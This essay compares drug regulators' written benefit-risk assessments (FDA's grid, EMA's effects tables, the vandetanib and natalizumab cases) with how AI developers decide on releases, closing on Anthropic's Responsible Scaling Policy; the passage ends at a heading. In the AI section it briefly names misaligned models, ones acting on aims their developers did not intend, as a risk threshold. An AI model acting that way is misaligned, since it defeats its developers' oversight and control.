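# Drug-Style Benefit-Risk Assessment as a Template for AI Release Decisions

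## How drug regulators put benefits and risks on paper

A benefit-risk assessment is a reasoned written judgment on whether a product's expected benefits outweigh its expected harms for a stated use. Drug regulators write one whenever a company applies to sell a new medicine. For a long time, their expert panels weighed benefits and harms in discussion, with no fixed way of setting out the trade-off (Chisholm, Sharry and Phillips, 2022, *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis for Benefit-Risk Analysis by National Regulatory Authorities*). During the 2010s, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the European Union, each adopted a standard written format. EMA slides describe the aim as a switch from "implicit" to "explicit" decision making.

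Companies that build advanced AI systems face a similar decision. A new model may be useful to millions of people and may also help a few of them do serious damage. The company itself usually decides whether to release the model, and it has to do so on incomplete evidence. Whether the drug regulators' format could help with such decisions depends on what the format contains and on the assumptions behind it.

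### What "safe" means in drug law

Under the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, FDA may approve a new drug only if it finds the drug safe and effective for the use described on its label. To show effectiveness, the company must supply "substantial evidence" that the drug does what the company claims. The Act does not define "safe", as Sara Eggers, who used to direct FDA's decision support staff, points out in Technology and Society's *Benefit–Risk Assessment in the Regulation of Pharmaceuticals* (2026). Almost every drug carries some chance of harm, so FDA could approve almost nothing if "safe" meant free of risk. FDA therefore weighs a drug's risks against its benefits. According to its guidance for companies, *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023), a company shows that a drug is safe by showing that its benefits outweigh its risks.

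On this reading, calling a drug safe requires a view of how much good it does. A drug is safe only for an indication, meaning the condition and the group of patients for which the regulator approves it. A chemotherapy approved for leukaemia would be rejected for headaches, even though its side effects are the same.

European law also centres on comparing benefits with risks. *Benefit/risk assessment of medicinal products* (Kouroumalis, 2019), a set of EMA training slides, quotes the definitions of "risk" and "risk/benefit balance" in Directive 2001/83. "Risk" covers any risk to patients' health or public health that relates to a medicine's quality, safety or efficacy, as well as undesirable effects on the environment.

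The company carries the burden of proof. It runs the trials and files the evidence, which can amount to terabytes. An FDA team drawn from ten or more disciplines then checks the studies and reruns the analyses, and a senior official signs the decision, usually within six to twelve months. If the evidence leaves too much doubt about whether benefits exceed risks, FDA refuses approval and tells the company what is missing. After approval, the company must keep reporting safety problems for as long as it sells the drug, and FDA can order new studies, change the label or, rarely, take the product off the market.

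FDA makes this judgment for the intended patients as a group, so it may turn down a drug that some well-informed patients would gladly take, for example when the benefit is modest and nobody can predict who will suffer an irreversible side effect. Where relevant, it also considers people who never take the drug. For vaccines, reviewers consider transmission of the disease, and for opioid painkillers they consider misuse and overdose among anyone who might get hold of the pills. Such harm to outsiders is a special case in drug regulation but would be the usual case for AI systems, whose misuse mostly hurts people other than the user.

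### FDA's grid

In 2012 Congress told the FDA to adopt a structured framework for weighing benefits and risks, but specified that the framework would not change the criteria for approval. The FDA's grid, which has four rows and a concluding box, is therefore a way of explaining decisions under the existing standard.

| Part of the grid | What FDA's reviewers consider there |
|---|---|
| Analysis of condition | Who has the disease, how it progresses, what it does to survival and daily life |
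| Current treatment options | How well existing treatments work, their side effects, which patients they fail |
| Benefit | Size and duration of the effect, how sure the estimate is, whether the trial measured something that matters to patients |
| Risk and risk management | Severity, frequency and reversibility of harms, gaps in the safety data, potential for misuse, whether precautions would work in practice |
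| Conclusions regarding benefit-risk | The overall judgment, in light of how serious the disease is and how well existing treatments meet patients' needs |

Each of the four rows has two columns. The left column, "Evidence and Uncertainties", gives the facts and the gaps in them. The right column, "Conclusions and Reasons", gives the reviewers' judgments about those facts. For a cancer drug, the left cell of the benefit row might give the share of patients whose tumours shrank and add that nobody yet knows whether those patients live longer. The right cell would explain whether the reviewers think shrinkage of that size is worth having, and why. Technology and Society describes this split between facts and judgments as an important feature of the design. It lets a reader accept the evidence and dispute the conclusion, or the other way round.

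The first two rows describe how bad the disease is and what patients can already take for it. The other rows depend on them, because reviewers cannot judge how much a benefit is worth, or how much harm is tolerable, until they know both. These rows should also include uncertainty, since doctors may not know how patients with a rare disease fare when untreated.

FDA's reviewers complete the grid near the end of their work and place it in the executive summary of the review, which the agency publishes for approved drugs. The grid requires no calculations, though reviewers can add them. FDA lists several findings that can support approving a drug despite serious risks, including a benefit on the most important outcome of a life-threatening disease or an advantage over existing therapies. The agency can also approve a drug with conditions, such as limiting the label to a subgroup that benefits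 more, choosing a lower dose, or requiring precautions from hospitals and doctors. In some cases, it can rely on the fact that patients will notice early whether the drug works and can stop if it doesn't.

### The value tree and the effects table

European assessors and drug companies commonly use two further formats, one to settle what counts and the other to record the figures.

A value tree is a branching diagram of the outcomes that matter to the decision. It starts with the overall balance, which splits into benefits and risks, and each of those splits into specific outcomes. *Effective communication in benefit-risk assessment* (Nonato, Suzumura and colleagues, 2026), which uses the multiple sclerosis drug natalizumab as its worked example, recommends drawing the tree at the planning stage, when a team from several disciplines can still debate what belongs in it. A tree has no numbers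 and, on its own, doesn't explain why an outcome was left out, so the paper advises publishing the assumptions with it.

Most of the skill in building the tree is keeping it small. In *A Structured Benefit-Risk Assessment Operating Model for Investigational Medicinal Products*, Sullivan, Zorenyi and colleagues (2023) at the drug company AstraZeneca aim for no more than two or three key benefits and six to eight key risks. They also warn against counting an event twice. For instance, a brain haemorrhage could appear among the benefits, as one of the cardiovascular events the drug is meant to prevent, and again among the harms, as a severe bleed.

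The effects table gives figures for the branches. EMA's *Benefit-risk methodology project* (2012) proposed the table and limited it to effects that appreciably affect the benefit-risk balance. An update, EMA's *Benefit-risk methodology project* (2014), reports that the table was first tried on nine drug applications between January and May 2013, and that the assessors' feedback was mostly favourable. By 2019, according to Kouroumalis, the table was part of the standard template for EMA's expert committee on human medicines.

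The 2014 update contains a filled-in table for vandetanib, a daily pill for medullary thyroid cancer, a rare form of the disease. EMA labelled the table a "hypothetical example" but took the contents from its own published assessment of the drug. The main evidence came from a trial that, according to ecancer, randomly assigned patients with inoperable tumours to vandetanib (231 patients) or placebo (100).

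| Effect | Short description | Unit | Placebo | Vandetanib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Favourable** | | | | |
| Progression-free survival (hazard ratio) | Time from randomisation to progression or death, judged by blinded independent reviewers | none | 1 | 0.46 (95% interval 0.31 to 0.69) |
| Progression-free survival (median) | Estimate from a Weibull model | months | 19.3 | 30.5 |
| Objective response rate | Patients whose tumours disappeared or shrank by at least 30% | % | 13 | 45 |
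| **Unfavourable** | | | | |
| Severe diarrhoea (grade 3–4) | Seven or more extra stools a day, incontinence, or danger to life | % | 2.0 | 10.8 |
| Severe QTc events (grade 3–4) | Heart's electrical cycle longer than 0.50 seconds, or a life-threatening rhythm disturbance | % | 1.0 | 13.4 |
| Severe infections (grade 3–4) | Infection needing intravenous drugs, or danger to life | % | 36.4 | 49.8 |

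The description column is probably the one readers skip most often, but it matters because "progression-free survival" can mean different things depending on who reads the scans and how the statisticians handle patients whose cancer has not yet progressed. When FDA approved vandetanib, ecancer reported trial figures of 22.6 months against 16.4, a gain of about six months, with a hazard ratio of 0.35. EMA's table shows a larger gain, about eleven months, but a less favorable hazard ratio of 0.46, which means that at any given moment patients on vandetanib were getting worse or dying at a little under half the rate of patients on placebo. EMA's medians are also estimates from a fitted curve, and the table has a place to say so.

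The placebo column is the comparator against which the assessors measure the product. Half of the patients on vandetanib had a severe infection, but so did more than a third of the patients on placebo. Subtracting the placebo column from the vandetanib column gives the drug's own contribution. For every hundred patients treated, about 32 more had a tumour response than on placebo, and about 13 more had a severe infection, 12 more a severe heart-rhythm finding and 9 more severe diarrhoea.

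Two more columns contain text that EMA's staff wrote for each half of the table as a whole. The first covers uncertainties and the strength of the evidence. For favourable effects, it lists a large and consistent effect on progression but none on overall survival, with the query "too early?" beside it. Progression and tumour shrinkage are surrogate endpoints, measurable stand-ins for the outcome that matters, and the table does not show whether patients live longer. Very few participants definitely lacked a mutation in the RET gene, and the drug may work less well in people without one. Too many answers were missing to show an effect on quality of life. For unfavourable effects, the column notes that the trial followed patients only briefly compared with how long they would need to take the pill, and that more of them might develop dangerous heart rhythms later.

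The final column, headed "References", matters as much as the figures because it links each open question to something that the company or the regulator will do about it. It lists a further study after approval for the doubt about the RET gene, a plan to explore a lower dose for the side effects, and a restriction of the drug to patients with symptomatic and aggressive disease for the heart risk.

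The table does not show whether the benefits outweigh the risks, or how many months without progression would make up for one dangerous heart rhythm. Nonato and colleagues call the data in such tables purely descriptive, so the table is part of a longer argument. EMA's public assessment report on vandetanib is 88 pages long, and its section on the benefit-risk balance is about three.

### From the table to a decision

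For the argument around the table, EMA's project team adapted a general guide to decision making by Hammond, Keeney and Raiffa. Its name, PrOACT-URL, is an acronym of its eight steps:

- **Problem:** the drug, the disease, the unmet need, and who is deciding
- **Objectives:** the aim, and the effects that will count for and against
- **Alternatives:** the options, such as approve, restrict or refuse, and the comparator
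- **Consequences:** how each option performs on each effect, in an effects table
- **Trade-offs:** the balance between favourable and unfavourable effects
- **Uncertainty:** how far doubts about the evidence change that balance
- **Risk tolerance:** how much risk the decision-maker will accept here, and why
- **Linked decisions:** consistency with past decisions, and the precedent for later ones

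Assessors first judge the balance of benefits and risks as if the figures were certain, then judge how much less favorable the uncertainty makes it. They work in this order so that readers can see whether a refusal is based on known harms or on missing evidence.

Most drugs need nothing more elaborate, but for close cases regulators can add multi-criteria decision analysis, which turns the effects table into a score. Experts score each result on a scale from 0 to 100 and weight each effect by its importance. An option's total is w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …, where v₁, v₂ and so on are its scores and w₁, w₂ and so on are weights that sum to one. Chisholm and colleagues describe how the maker of Gardasil used such a model when it wanted to add the prevention of anal cancer to the vaccine's approved uses. The model gave vaccination 66 points and no vaccination 46, and changing the assumptions barely affected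 the result. FDA first used the method for the blood-thinner ticagrelor, where experts had to weigh fewer heart attacks and strokes against more bleeding, and the agency approved the new use.

The score is only as good as its weights, which are opinions. Sullivan and colleagues know of no consensus on the best way to set them. To test how much disagreement about the weights matters, assessors can vary each one over its full range and note where the preferred option changes, as EMA's 2012 report shows. If a shift of less than five points in one weight reverses the result, the case is finely balanced, and experts who disagree about that weight will reach different conclusions about the drug.

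### Where risk tolerance enters

Risk tolerance is how much harm, or uncertainty about harm, the decision-maker will accept for a given benefit. It varies with the disease. FDA accepts greater risk where patients have no other treatment, and less where safer options exist or where healthy people would take the drug to prevent an illness. Twelve extra heart-rhythm findings per hundred patients may be tolerable in a drug for a fatal cancer, but would lead FDA to reject a drug for a mild rash.

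Vandetanib's benefit-risk balance differs among patients with the same disease. Medullary thyroid cancer can be aggressive, but some patients have few symptoms. EMA limited the drug to aggressive and symptomatic cases because the restriction allowed a positive balance, as Medical Xpress (2013) reported in an article on a later German assessment. The heart risk was the same for everyone, but patients whose cancer was not yet doing much damage were likely to gain too little to justify it. The restriction also meant that the approved group no longer matched the people in the trial, whose results the effects table reports.

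Regulators may accept more uncertainty, as well as more harm, when patients have few other options. In March 2018 FDA approved ibalizumab for adults with HIV that had become resistant to multiple drugs. According to Technology and Society, the agency accepted more uncertainty for these patients, whose treatments had stopped working, than it would have for most people with HIV, who have many good treatments. FDA makes a similar trade-off in accelerated approval, which lets a drug for a serious disease onto the market based on a surrogate endpoint and requires the company to confirm the real benefit afterwards. FDA estimates that this has brought certain cancer treatments to patients a median of three years sooner. But Makena, a drug to prevent repeated premature birth, received accelerated approval in 2011 and was not removed until 2023, after the evidence had failed to confirm a meaningful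 benefit.

However serious the disease, the company must still provide substantial evidence that the drug works. For more serious diseases, the regulator accepts more risk and imprecision, and both the FDA grid and PrOACT-URL have a place where it must give its reasons.

### How AI developers decide now

Developers of the most advanced AI systems mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, such as skill at helping someone build a biological weapon, at which the company's own policy requires stronger safeguards. These include filters on the model's answers, limits on who can use it and tighter security around the model. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that such thresholds use capability as a proxy for risk, whereas aviation and nuclear regulators set numerical limits on the harm itself. In the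 2025 policies they reviewed, Meta used a threshold mainly to decide when to halt development or release, while Anthropic and OpenAI used it to decide when to add specific protections.

Developers report the results to the public chiefly through a system card, a document published with a model that describes its tests and safeguards. Some developers have also begun to write safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a document in which the developer argues step by step, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough for a particular setting. The document states its scope and objectives, and the reader should assume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. A drug company filing for approval has much the same burden of proof.

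The resemblance does not extend to the objective. In a safety case, the developer typically has to show that risk stays below some ceiling. Most threshold policies require the developer to show that the model lacks a dangerous ability or has adequate protections. Neither argument includes the good the model would do, so a useless model and a very useful one face the same test. Ziosi and colleagues found only "limited reference" to costs and benefits in developers' policies. They name Meta, which pairs its risk assessments with benefit assessments, and Anthropic, which weighs the two when it sets its deployment standards. They are also wary of the obvious remedy, cost-benefit analysis, which they argue works poorly with high uncertainty, benefits spread across the whole public and harms that nobody can quantify. Frontier AI involves all of these.

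## Natalizumab: a drug withdrawn and returned

An effects table does not weigh benefits against harms. A group of researchers quantified that trade-off for natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug. Natalizumab prevents relapses in a large share of patients but gives a very small share a brain infection that can kill them. It went on sale in the United States, came off the market the following year because of the infection, and returned a year after that. Regulators therefore weighed the same benefits and harms more than once, with more evidence each time.

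### Approval, withdrawal and return

Multiple sclerosis is the most common disabling neurological disorder in young adults. It affects about one person in a thousand in Western countries and usually starts between the ages of 20 and 40. The immune system damages the insulation around nerve fibres. About 85% of patients have relapses with partial or full recovery in between, though most still get worse over the years. Natalizumab is an antibody that keeps white blood cells in the blood from entering the brain.

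Keeping immune cells out of the brain probably also explains the drug's worst side effect, progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection caused by the JC virus. Many people carry this virus without harm, and it leads to PML only when something has weakened the immune system. PML strips the insulation from nerves and can cause severe disability and death. Its early symptoms can look like a multiple sclerosis attack, so doctors may at first mistake it for one.

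FDA approved natalizumab for relapsing-remitting multiple sclerosis in 2004, and sales stopped in 2005 after patients developed PML. *IMI WP5 Report 1:b:iv Benefit-Risk Wave 1 case study report* (Nixon, Nguyen and colleagues, 2013) describes the limited evidence at that point. Two patients with multiple sclerosis had developed PML, and one had died. Both had taken natalizumab with interferon beta for more than two years. The company found a third case when it reviewed its Crohn's disease trials, in a patient whose death doctors had attributed to a brain tumour.

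In 2006 the drug returned to the US market because patients wanted it back, with strict measures to limit the risk. These included restricting distribution to doctors, pharmacies and patients enrolled in a programme. The European Union first authorised natalizumab on 27 June 2006, for a narrower group. Patients had to have either highly active disease despite a full course of interferon beta, or severe disease with two or more disabling relapses in a year. They also had to take natalizumab without other disease-modifying drugs. The estimated risk of PML was about 1 in 1,000 after 18 months of treatment. Because both multiple sclerosis patients with PML had been taking two drugs, PML was still considered a potential rather than an established risk of natalizumab on its own.

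That changed once more patients had taken the drug alone for longer. Between July 2008 and October 2009, doctors around the world reported 23 confirmed cases of PML, four of them fatal, and EMA's expert committee opened a review. By the end of the review in January 2010 there were 31 cases, 23 of them in patients who had taken the drug for more than two years. The committee put the risk at about 1 in 1,000 for people treated that long. It kept natalizumab on the market for patients with highly active disease, who had few other treatments, and recommended changes to the product information to help patients and doctors spot PML early. By May 2011, reports from ordinary use gave an overall rate of 1.51 per 1,000 patients, with a 95% interval of 1.27 to 1.79. That year the US label also added antibodies to the JC virus as a risk factor.

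### The value tree and the effects table

Nixon and his co-authors worked for PROTECT, a research consortium coordinated by EMA and partly funded by drug companies. Seven of the nine authors came from drug companies, one from Imperial College and one from the Spanish regulator. They chose natalizumab to test assessment methods on a hard case, and stress that they were not reopening any regulator's decision.

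They first drew a value tree, which Nixon (2015), in *From Qualitative to Quantitative Benefit-Risk Decision-Making*, sets out like this:

- Benefits
  - Convenience: how, and how often, the patient takes the drug
  - Relapse: number of relapses in two years
  - Disability progression: share of patients whose disability worsens within two years
- Risks
  - Infection: reactivation of serious herpes infections; PML
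  - Reproductive toxicity: congenital abnormalities
  - Liver toxicity: raised liver enzymes
  - Neurological: seizures
  - Other: infusion or injection reactions; hypersensitivity reactions; flu-like reactions

The team left out outcomes that stood in for others on the tree, close duplicates, and side effects that doctors can easily manage. It wanted to add quality of life, life expectancy and brain lesions, but the main trials did not report comparable data on these for every drug. The team notes that leaving an outcome off the tree amounts to giving it a weight of zero. What counted as a benefit therefore depended partly on which data were available.

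The effects table compares natalizumab with placebo at the time of the European review. Each figure is the number of patients per 1,000 who had the event over two years.

| Effect | Natalizumab | Placebo | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Favourable** | | | |
| Convenience | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| At least one relapse | 280 | 540 | −260 (−326 to −195) |
| Disability progression | 110 | 230 | −120 |
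| **Unfavourable** | | | |
| Serious herpes infection | 80 | 70 | +10 (−26 to 45) |
| PML | 2 | 0 | +2 |
| Raised liver enzymes | 50 | 40 | +10 (−16 to 38) |
| Congenital abnormalities | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| Seizures | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Infusion or injection reactions | 236 | 180 | +56 (6 to 114) |
| Hypersensitivity reactions | 90 | 40 | +50 (20 to 82) |
| Flu-like reactions | 399 | 400 | −1 (−114 to 114) |

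The 2 in the PML row is 1.5 rounded up. The benefit figures, for relapse and disability, come from a randomised trial that enrolled 942 patients, 91% of whom completed it. Nobody in the trials developed PML on natalizumab alone, so the team took the PML rate from post-approval reports and assumed it applied to about two years of treatment.

The other rows are less reliable than they look. In the version that Nixon presented in 2015, the placebo figure for infusion reactions is 0 instead of 180, and the rows for herpes infections and hypersensitivity show no events in either group. The team had noted that different experts select different data, but a reader of the finished table could not see how much depended on that selection.

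### One brain infection against many relapses

For every 1,000 patients who take natalizumab for two years instead of placebo, 260 fewer have a relapse, 120 fewer become more disabled and 1.5 more develop PML. As a first estimate of the trade-off, about 170 patients avoid any relapse and 80 avoid worsening disability for each extra case of PML. Many patients have several relapses, and the two-year average was 1.46 per patient on placebo and 0.47 on natalizumab, so the drug prevents about 660 relapses for each extra case of PML.

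Doctors often turn such differences into a number needed to treat, which is how many patients must take a drug for one to benefit, and a number needed to harm. Compared with placebo, natalizumab spares one patient a relapse for about every 4 treated, spares one a worsening of disability for about every 8, and causes one case of PML for about every 670. PROTECT's *Number needed to treat and Number needed to harm* instead compares natalizumab with glatiramer acetate, an older drug, and gives corresponding numbers of 5, 14 and 1,000, using the lower PML estimate from the time of approval.

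Deciding whether sparing 80 people further disability is worth one case of PML requires a judgment of how bad each event is, which these ratios don't provide. In September 2011 the team asked two members of the European Multiple-Sclerosis Platform, a patients' organisation, to make that judgment. The team told them to imagine every outcome at its worst level and pick the one they would most want to move to its best. That outcome got 100 points, and they scored the others relative to it, first within each branch of the tree and then between branches. The team had asked them to answer as a regulator deciding on behalf of patients, but they felt unable to do that and gave their own values.

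PML received 55.9% of the total weight, disability progression 5.6% and relapse 3.9%, so the two representatives considered one case of PML about as bad as ten patients becoming more disabled. Multiplying each difference in the effects table by its weight, in units of one disability progression, gives the following balance per 1,000 patients.

| Effect of natalizumab against placebo | Patients per 1,000 | Weight of one event | Contribution |
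|---|---|---|---|
| Relapse avoided | 260 | 0.7 | +181 |
| Disability progression avoided | 120 | 1 | +120 |
| Infusion or injection reaction | 56 | 0.5 | −28 |
| Raised liver enzymes | 10 | 2 | −20 |
| PML | 1.5 | 10 | −15 |
| Serious herpes infection | 10 | 1.2 | −12 |
| Hypersensitivity reaction | 50 | 0.2 | −10 |
| **Balance** | | | **+216** |

Natalizumab comes out far ahead, and PML hardly affects the result. PML took the drug off the market, but it counts for less than infusion reactions because so few patients get it. The researchers repeated the exercise with full multi-criteria decision analysis, counting every relapse and using the placebo figure of 0 for infusion reactions. In that version, infusion reactions counted for almost nine times as much as PML, according to the table that Nonato and colleagues reprint.

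The two representatives probably did not mean all of this. Compared with becoming more disabled, their weights make an infusion reaction half as bad and a raised liver enzyme twice as bad. Nixon and colleagues blame the procedure for the infusion result. The representatives compared infusion reactions and disability each with PML, not directly with each other, and people are poor at judging very large ratios. Patients may also underrate a harm they have never experienced. The team concludes that the procedure may have set the weight of PML too low. It also notes that regulators usually pull drugs for rare, very serious harms, which this kind of scoring makes look small.

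### When the risk or the weight goes up

Because the weights are doubtful, it helps to know how wrong they would have to be to change the answer. Nixon and colleagues worked backwards from the 2005 withdrawal. Given the PML rate known at the time and the disability that the drug prevented, taking it off the market implied that one case of PML was as bad as about 60 disability progressions, six times the weight that patient representatives gave it. That calculation assumes the whole difference comes from values. But nobody knew in 2005 how many more cases would appear, so a regulator who shared the patients' values exactly could still have wanted to take the drug off the market to find out.

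The table below gives the balance per 1,000 patients for three weights and three rates of PML, with everything else unchanged. The middle weight is simply a value between the other two. A negative number means placebo does better.

| PML cases per 1,000 | One PML case as bad as 10 progressions | As bad as 30 | As bad as 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +216 | +186 | +141 |
| 3 | +201 | +141 | +51 |
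| 10 | +131 | −69 | −369 |

At the representatives' weight, PML would cancel the drug's advantage at about 23 cases per 1,000. At a weight of 60 progressions per case, it would do so at about 4 per 1,000. PROTECT's *MCDA (Deterministic)* reports a similar test with the other scoring method, and the balance again stays positive when the PML rate doubles and its weight rises sixfold.

The average PML rate of 1.5 per 1,000 covers patients with very different risks. Most of the cases up to January 2010 were in people who had taken the drug for more than two years. A patient who has never been infected with the JC virus has a much lower risk than one who carries it, which is why the antibody test matters. For a patient whose risk is close to zero, the weight given to PML makes no difference. The European product information put the frequency of PML between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and at the top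 of that range the decision depends almost entirely on how much the patient fears the infection. Nixon and colleagues left the antibody test out of their calculations because little about it was public yet and the European committee had not had it in 2010. The benefit also varies. Regulators reserved the drug for people with very active disease partly because results from a subgroup of such patients, 148 on natalizumab and 61 on placebo, confirmed that it worked for them.

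Timing complicates this further, since the relapses a patient avoids come early and PML tends to come late. The team had heard second-hand of patients who would rather play with their children now and accept the risk of PML in a few years. It considered giving later harms less weight but decided against it, because the benefit also kept growing over the two years of the trial. But a two-year table ends just as the risk starts to climb, and by 2015 Nixon was using a five-year horizon for PML.

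The scoring also assumes that the tenth case of PML is exactly as bad as the first. A regulator might instead decide that the drug is unacceptable above a certain rate of PML, however much it benefits other patients. The team mentioned this option but did not use it. Most AI developers' threshold policies work in a similar way.

*A decade of natalizumab and PML* argues that regulators and doctors never openly discussed the risk as it grew, and that a "rather silent but very considerable shift" moved the added risk onto doctors and patients. The European review of 2009 and 2010 is some evidence of open discussion, but it took place before anyone had figures for much longer use.

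### Why regulators could make the judgment

This arithmetic needs a rate for each outcome, and those rates come from the way drug companies and regulators gather evidence. The placebo group mattered most for estimating the benefits. Patients on placebo in multiple sclerosis trials often seem to stabilise for a while, partly because people tend to join a trial after a bad spell and would have improved anyway. Without the placebo group, researchers would have attributed that improvement to natalizumab.

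The comparison with placebo was less useful to patients, who had to choose between natalizumab and another drug. No trial had compared the drugs directly, so the team compared them indirectly, using each drug's own placebo trial. In the interferon trial, 62% of patients on the drug and 74% on placebo had a relapse. Applying that ratio to the 54% of placebo patients who relapsed in the natalizumab trial gives an estimated relapse rate of 45% for interferon, against 28% for natalizumab. Against either interferon or glatiramer, the balance shrinks from 216 to about 180 disability progressions per 1,000 patients. This method assumes that a drug's relative effect is the same in different groups of patients. That assumption is shaky here because most people in the trials had never had treatment, while many of those who would get natalizumab had already failed on interferon.

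Regulators could also count cases of PML. Doctors can diagnose it, although a negative spinal fluid test does not rule it out. The researchers assumed that it never occurs in patients on placebo or the older drugs, so they attributed every case to natalizumab. They still needed to know how many people were taking the drug and for how long. In July 2011, a joint FDA-EMA workshop compared the number of cases with the number of patients in each interval of treatment. The trials were too small to measure so rare a harm, so these figures had to come from follow-up after approval, which is much easier when a programme enrols every patient.

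With natalizumab, the same patient bore the risk and received the benefit, and could read the warning, talk to a doctor and refuse. PROTECT's *What are the lessons learned?* reports that regulators and patients at first saw the drug very differently, and advises anyone modelling a complex case to ask patients for their values. EMA consulted patients' organisations during the 2009 review. When people misuse AI models, the harm mostly falls on others, so asking users for their values would not settle whether that harm is acceptable.

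### What the published reports leave out

The weights in the natalizumab case came from a research exercise done more than a year after the European committee's decision. Nixon and colleagues report that the committee concluded the benefits continued to outweigh the risks for patients with highly active disease. The conclusion they report gave no figure for how many relapses or how much disability would equal one case of PML.

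That is normal. *Can Standardisation of the Public Assessment Report Improve Benefit-Risk Communication?* (Keyter, Salek and colleagues, 2020) compared published reports by the Australian, Canadian, European and US regulators on three new drugs, for diabetes, migraine and cancer, with a standard eight-step template. It found nothing on the weighting of benefits and risks in the Australian, Canadian or US reports. The European reports had a section on the importance of the effects, and only they included an effects table. But that section is written in words, so two readers can agree with every sentence and still have quite different views of how much risk a given benefit justifies.

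Uncertainty gets more space in the European template, which since 2011 has had separate sections for doubts about favourable and unfavourable effects. In *Uncertainties about the benefit-risk balance of oncology medicines*, Taams, Herberts and colleagues (2024) reviewed these sections for all 121 cancer drugs with a new active substance that the EU authorised on a full application between 2011 and 2022. One researcher extracted every statement of a specific concern, and colleagues checked the classification without seeing each other's answers. They counted 800 uncertainties, with a median of 6 per drug (range 0 to 23). Half were about safety and 40% about efficacy. The most common concerned particular side effects, the size of the benefit, or how the drug works in subgroups such as older patients. Only ten, about 1%, concerned how people would use the drug in practice, such as dosing errors.

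The median number of doubts listed per drug rose from 4 in 2011–2014 to 7 in 2019–2022, almost entirely because of more doubts about efficacy. Drugs with a conditional authorisation, which the EU grants on incomplete data when the need is great, had a median of 7, compared with 5 for standard approvals. A longer list could mean weaker evidence or more careful reviewers, and the count alone doesn't show which.

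The process is weaker at recording these doubts. Zafiropoulos, Pignatti and colleagues (2025), in *A model structure for describing uncertainties in benefit-risk assessment*, found 263 uncertainties in 64 European reports on cancer drugs from 2011 to 2017, and no consistent way of describing them. Some reviewers described the missing information, others its consequences, and others what the company should do next. The template calls for key uncertainties but doesn't define the term. A reader who learns only that overall survival is uncertain cannot tell why, or whether anyone will try to resolve the uncertainty.

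The researchers propose that each entry state its cause, what it affects, what kind of doubt it is, and how the regulator deals with it. In one of their invented examples, the company has run no randomised trial, so nobody can estimate the effect on survival, and a comparison with old published data is unreliable. Based on a trial in a related disease, the regulator assumes that the drug works, but it requires a new randomised trial and puts a warning in the product information. When the researchers sorted the 263 real entries this way, three-quarters involved too little information and a fifth involved information that reviewers could not trust. About two-thirds stemmed from choices that the company had made in developing the drug and could, at least in theory, have avoided.

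They acknowledge that their scheme does not record how serious an uncertainty is, and suggest inferring it from the regulator's response, since a demand for a new trial suggests a more serious concern than a line in the leaflet. Regulators do grade their doubts during the review. The Dutch Medicines Evaluation Board sorts its questions to the company into "major objections", which can block approval, and "other concerns", which cannot. Reviewers following the European template then leave out doubts that the company has resolved, so the final report contains only the unresolved ones.

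It also contains only what reviewers thought to look for. Hoek, Brenninkmeijer and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the credibility of a drug's effects*, studied how the Dutch board works. For 11 months, one of them followed two drugs through the process, attended 41 weekly assessor meetings and eight board meetings, took notes on about 40 drugs and interviewed eight people. Much of the discussion she saw concerned difficult cases, which one interviewee estimated at about one in four. Assessors worked somewhat like investigators, and needed effort and experience to find weaknesses in a company's file. How far they believed a study also depended partly on whether the company had designed and presented it as they expected. Hoek and colleagues recommend that regulators rely less on evidence produced by the applicant.

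## Anthropic's written risk-benefit determinations

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has committed to explaining in writing whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. The commitment is part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk, which Anthropic defines as the most severe harms that advanced AI could cause, such as threats to humanity's survival. Anthropic first published the policy in September 2023 and rewrote it in February 2026. The rewritten policy requires it to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. By August 2026 it had published two, and in both it concluded that its work passes a "societal cost-benefit test".

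These determinations are probably the closest any AI developer has come to a drug regulator's benefit-risk assessment. The biggest difference is that Anthropic supplies the evidence and judges it under a standard it wrote.

### How the policy changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in its current form on 8 July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations apply at four capability thresholds: help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with new ones, misaligned models (those that act on aims their developers did not intend) in places where they could do great damage, and AI that automates research and development. Anthropic says that it cannot promise to follow the recommendations unless others do. In earlier versions of the policy, it promised not to train or deploy models without adequate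 safeguards, whatever its competitors were doing.

It gives a collective action problem as the reason. If one developer stopped to build safeguards while others carried on without them, the least careful companies would set the pace of AI development, and the developer that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

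The company still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, but pausing is otherwise optional. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably doubled the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until it matches them.

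Anthropic has revised the policy four times since the rewrite. The following history comes from the policy's changelog and the log on Anthropic's website (Anthropic, 2026).

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First policy |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Replaced fixed tests with a general argument that a model is far enough from each threshold |
| 2.1 and 2.2 | March and May 2025 | Added and split thresholds; excluded sophisticated insiders from one security standard |
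| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Introduced Risk Reports and public safety goals; made most of the promise to delay depend on competitors |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarified the automated research threshold; stated that Anthropic may pause whenever it chooses |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Let Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Reworded the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
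| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revised the automated research threshold again; reduced the minimum number of staff who see a fully unredacted report |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body separate from the board, which Anthropic set up to help keep the company to its public mission.

### What a Risk Report has to contain

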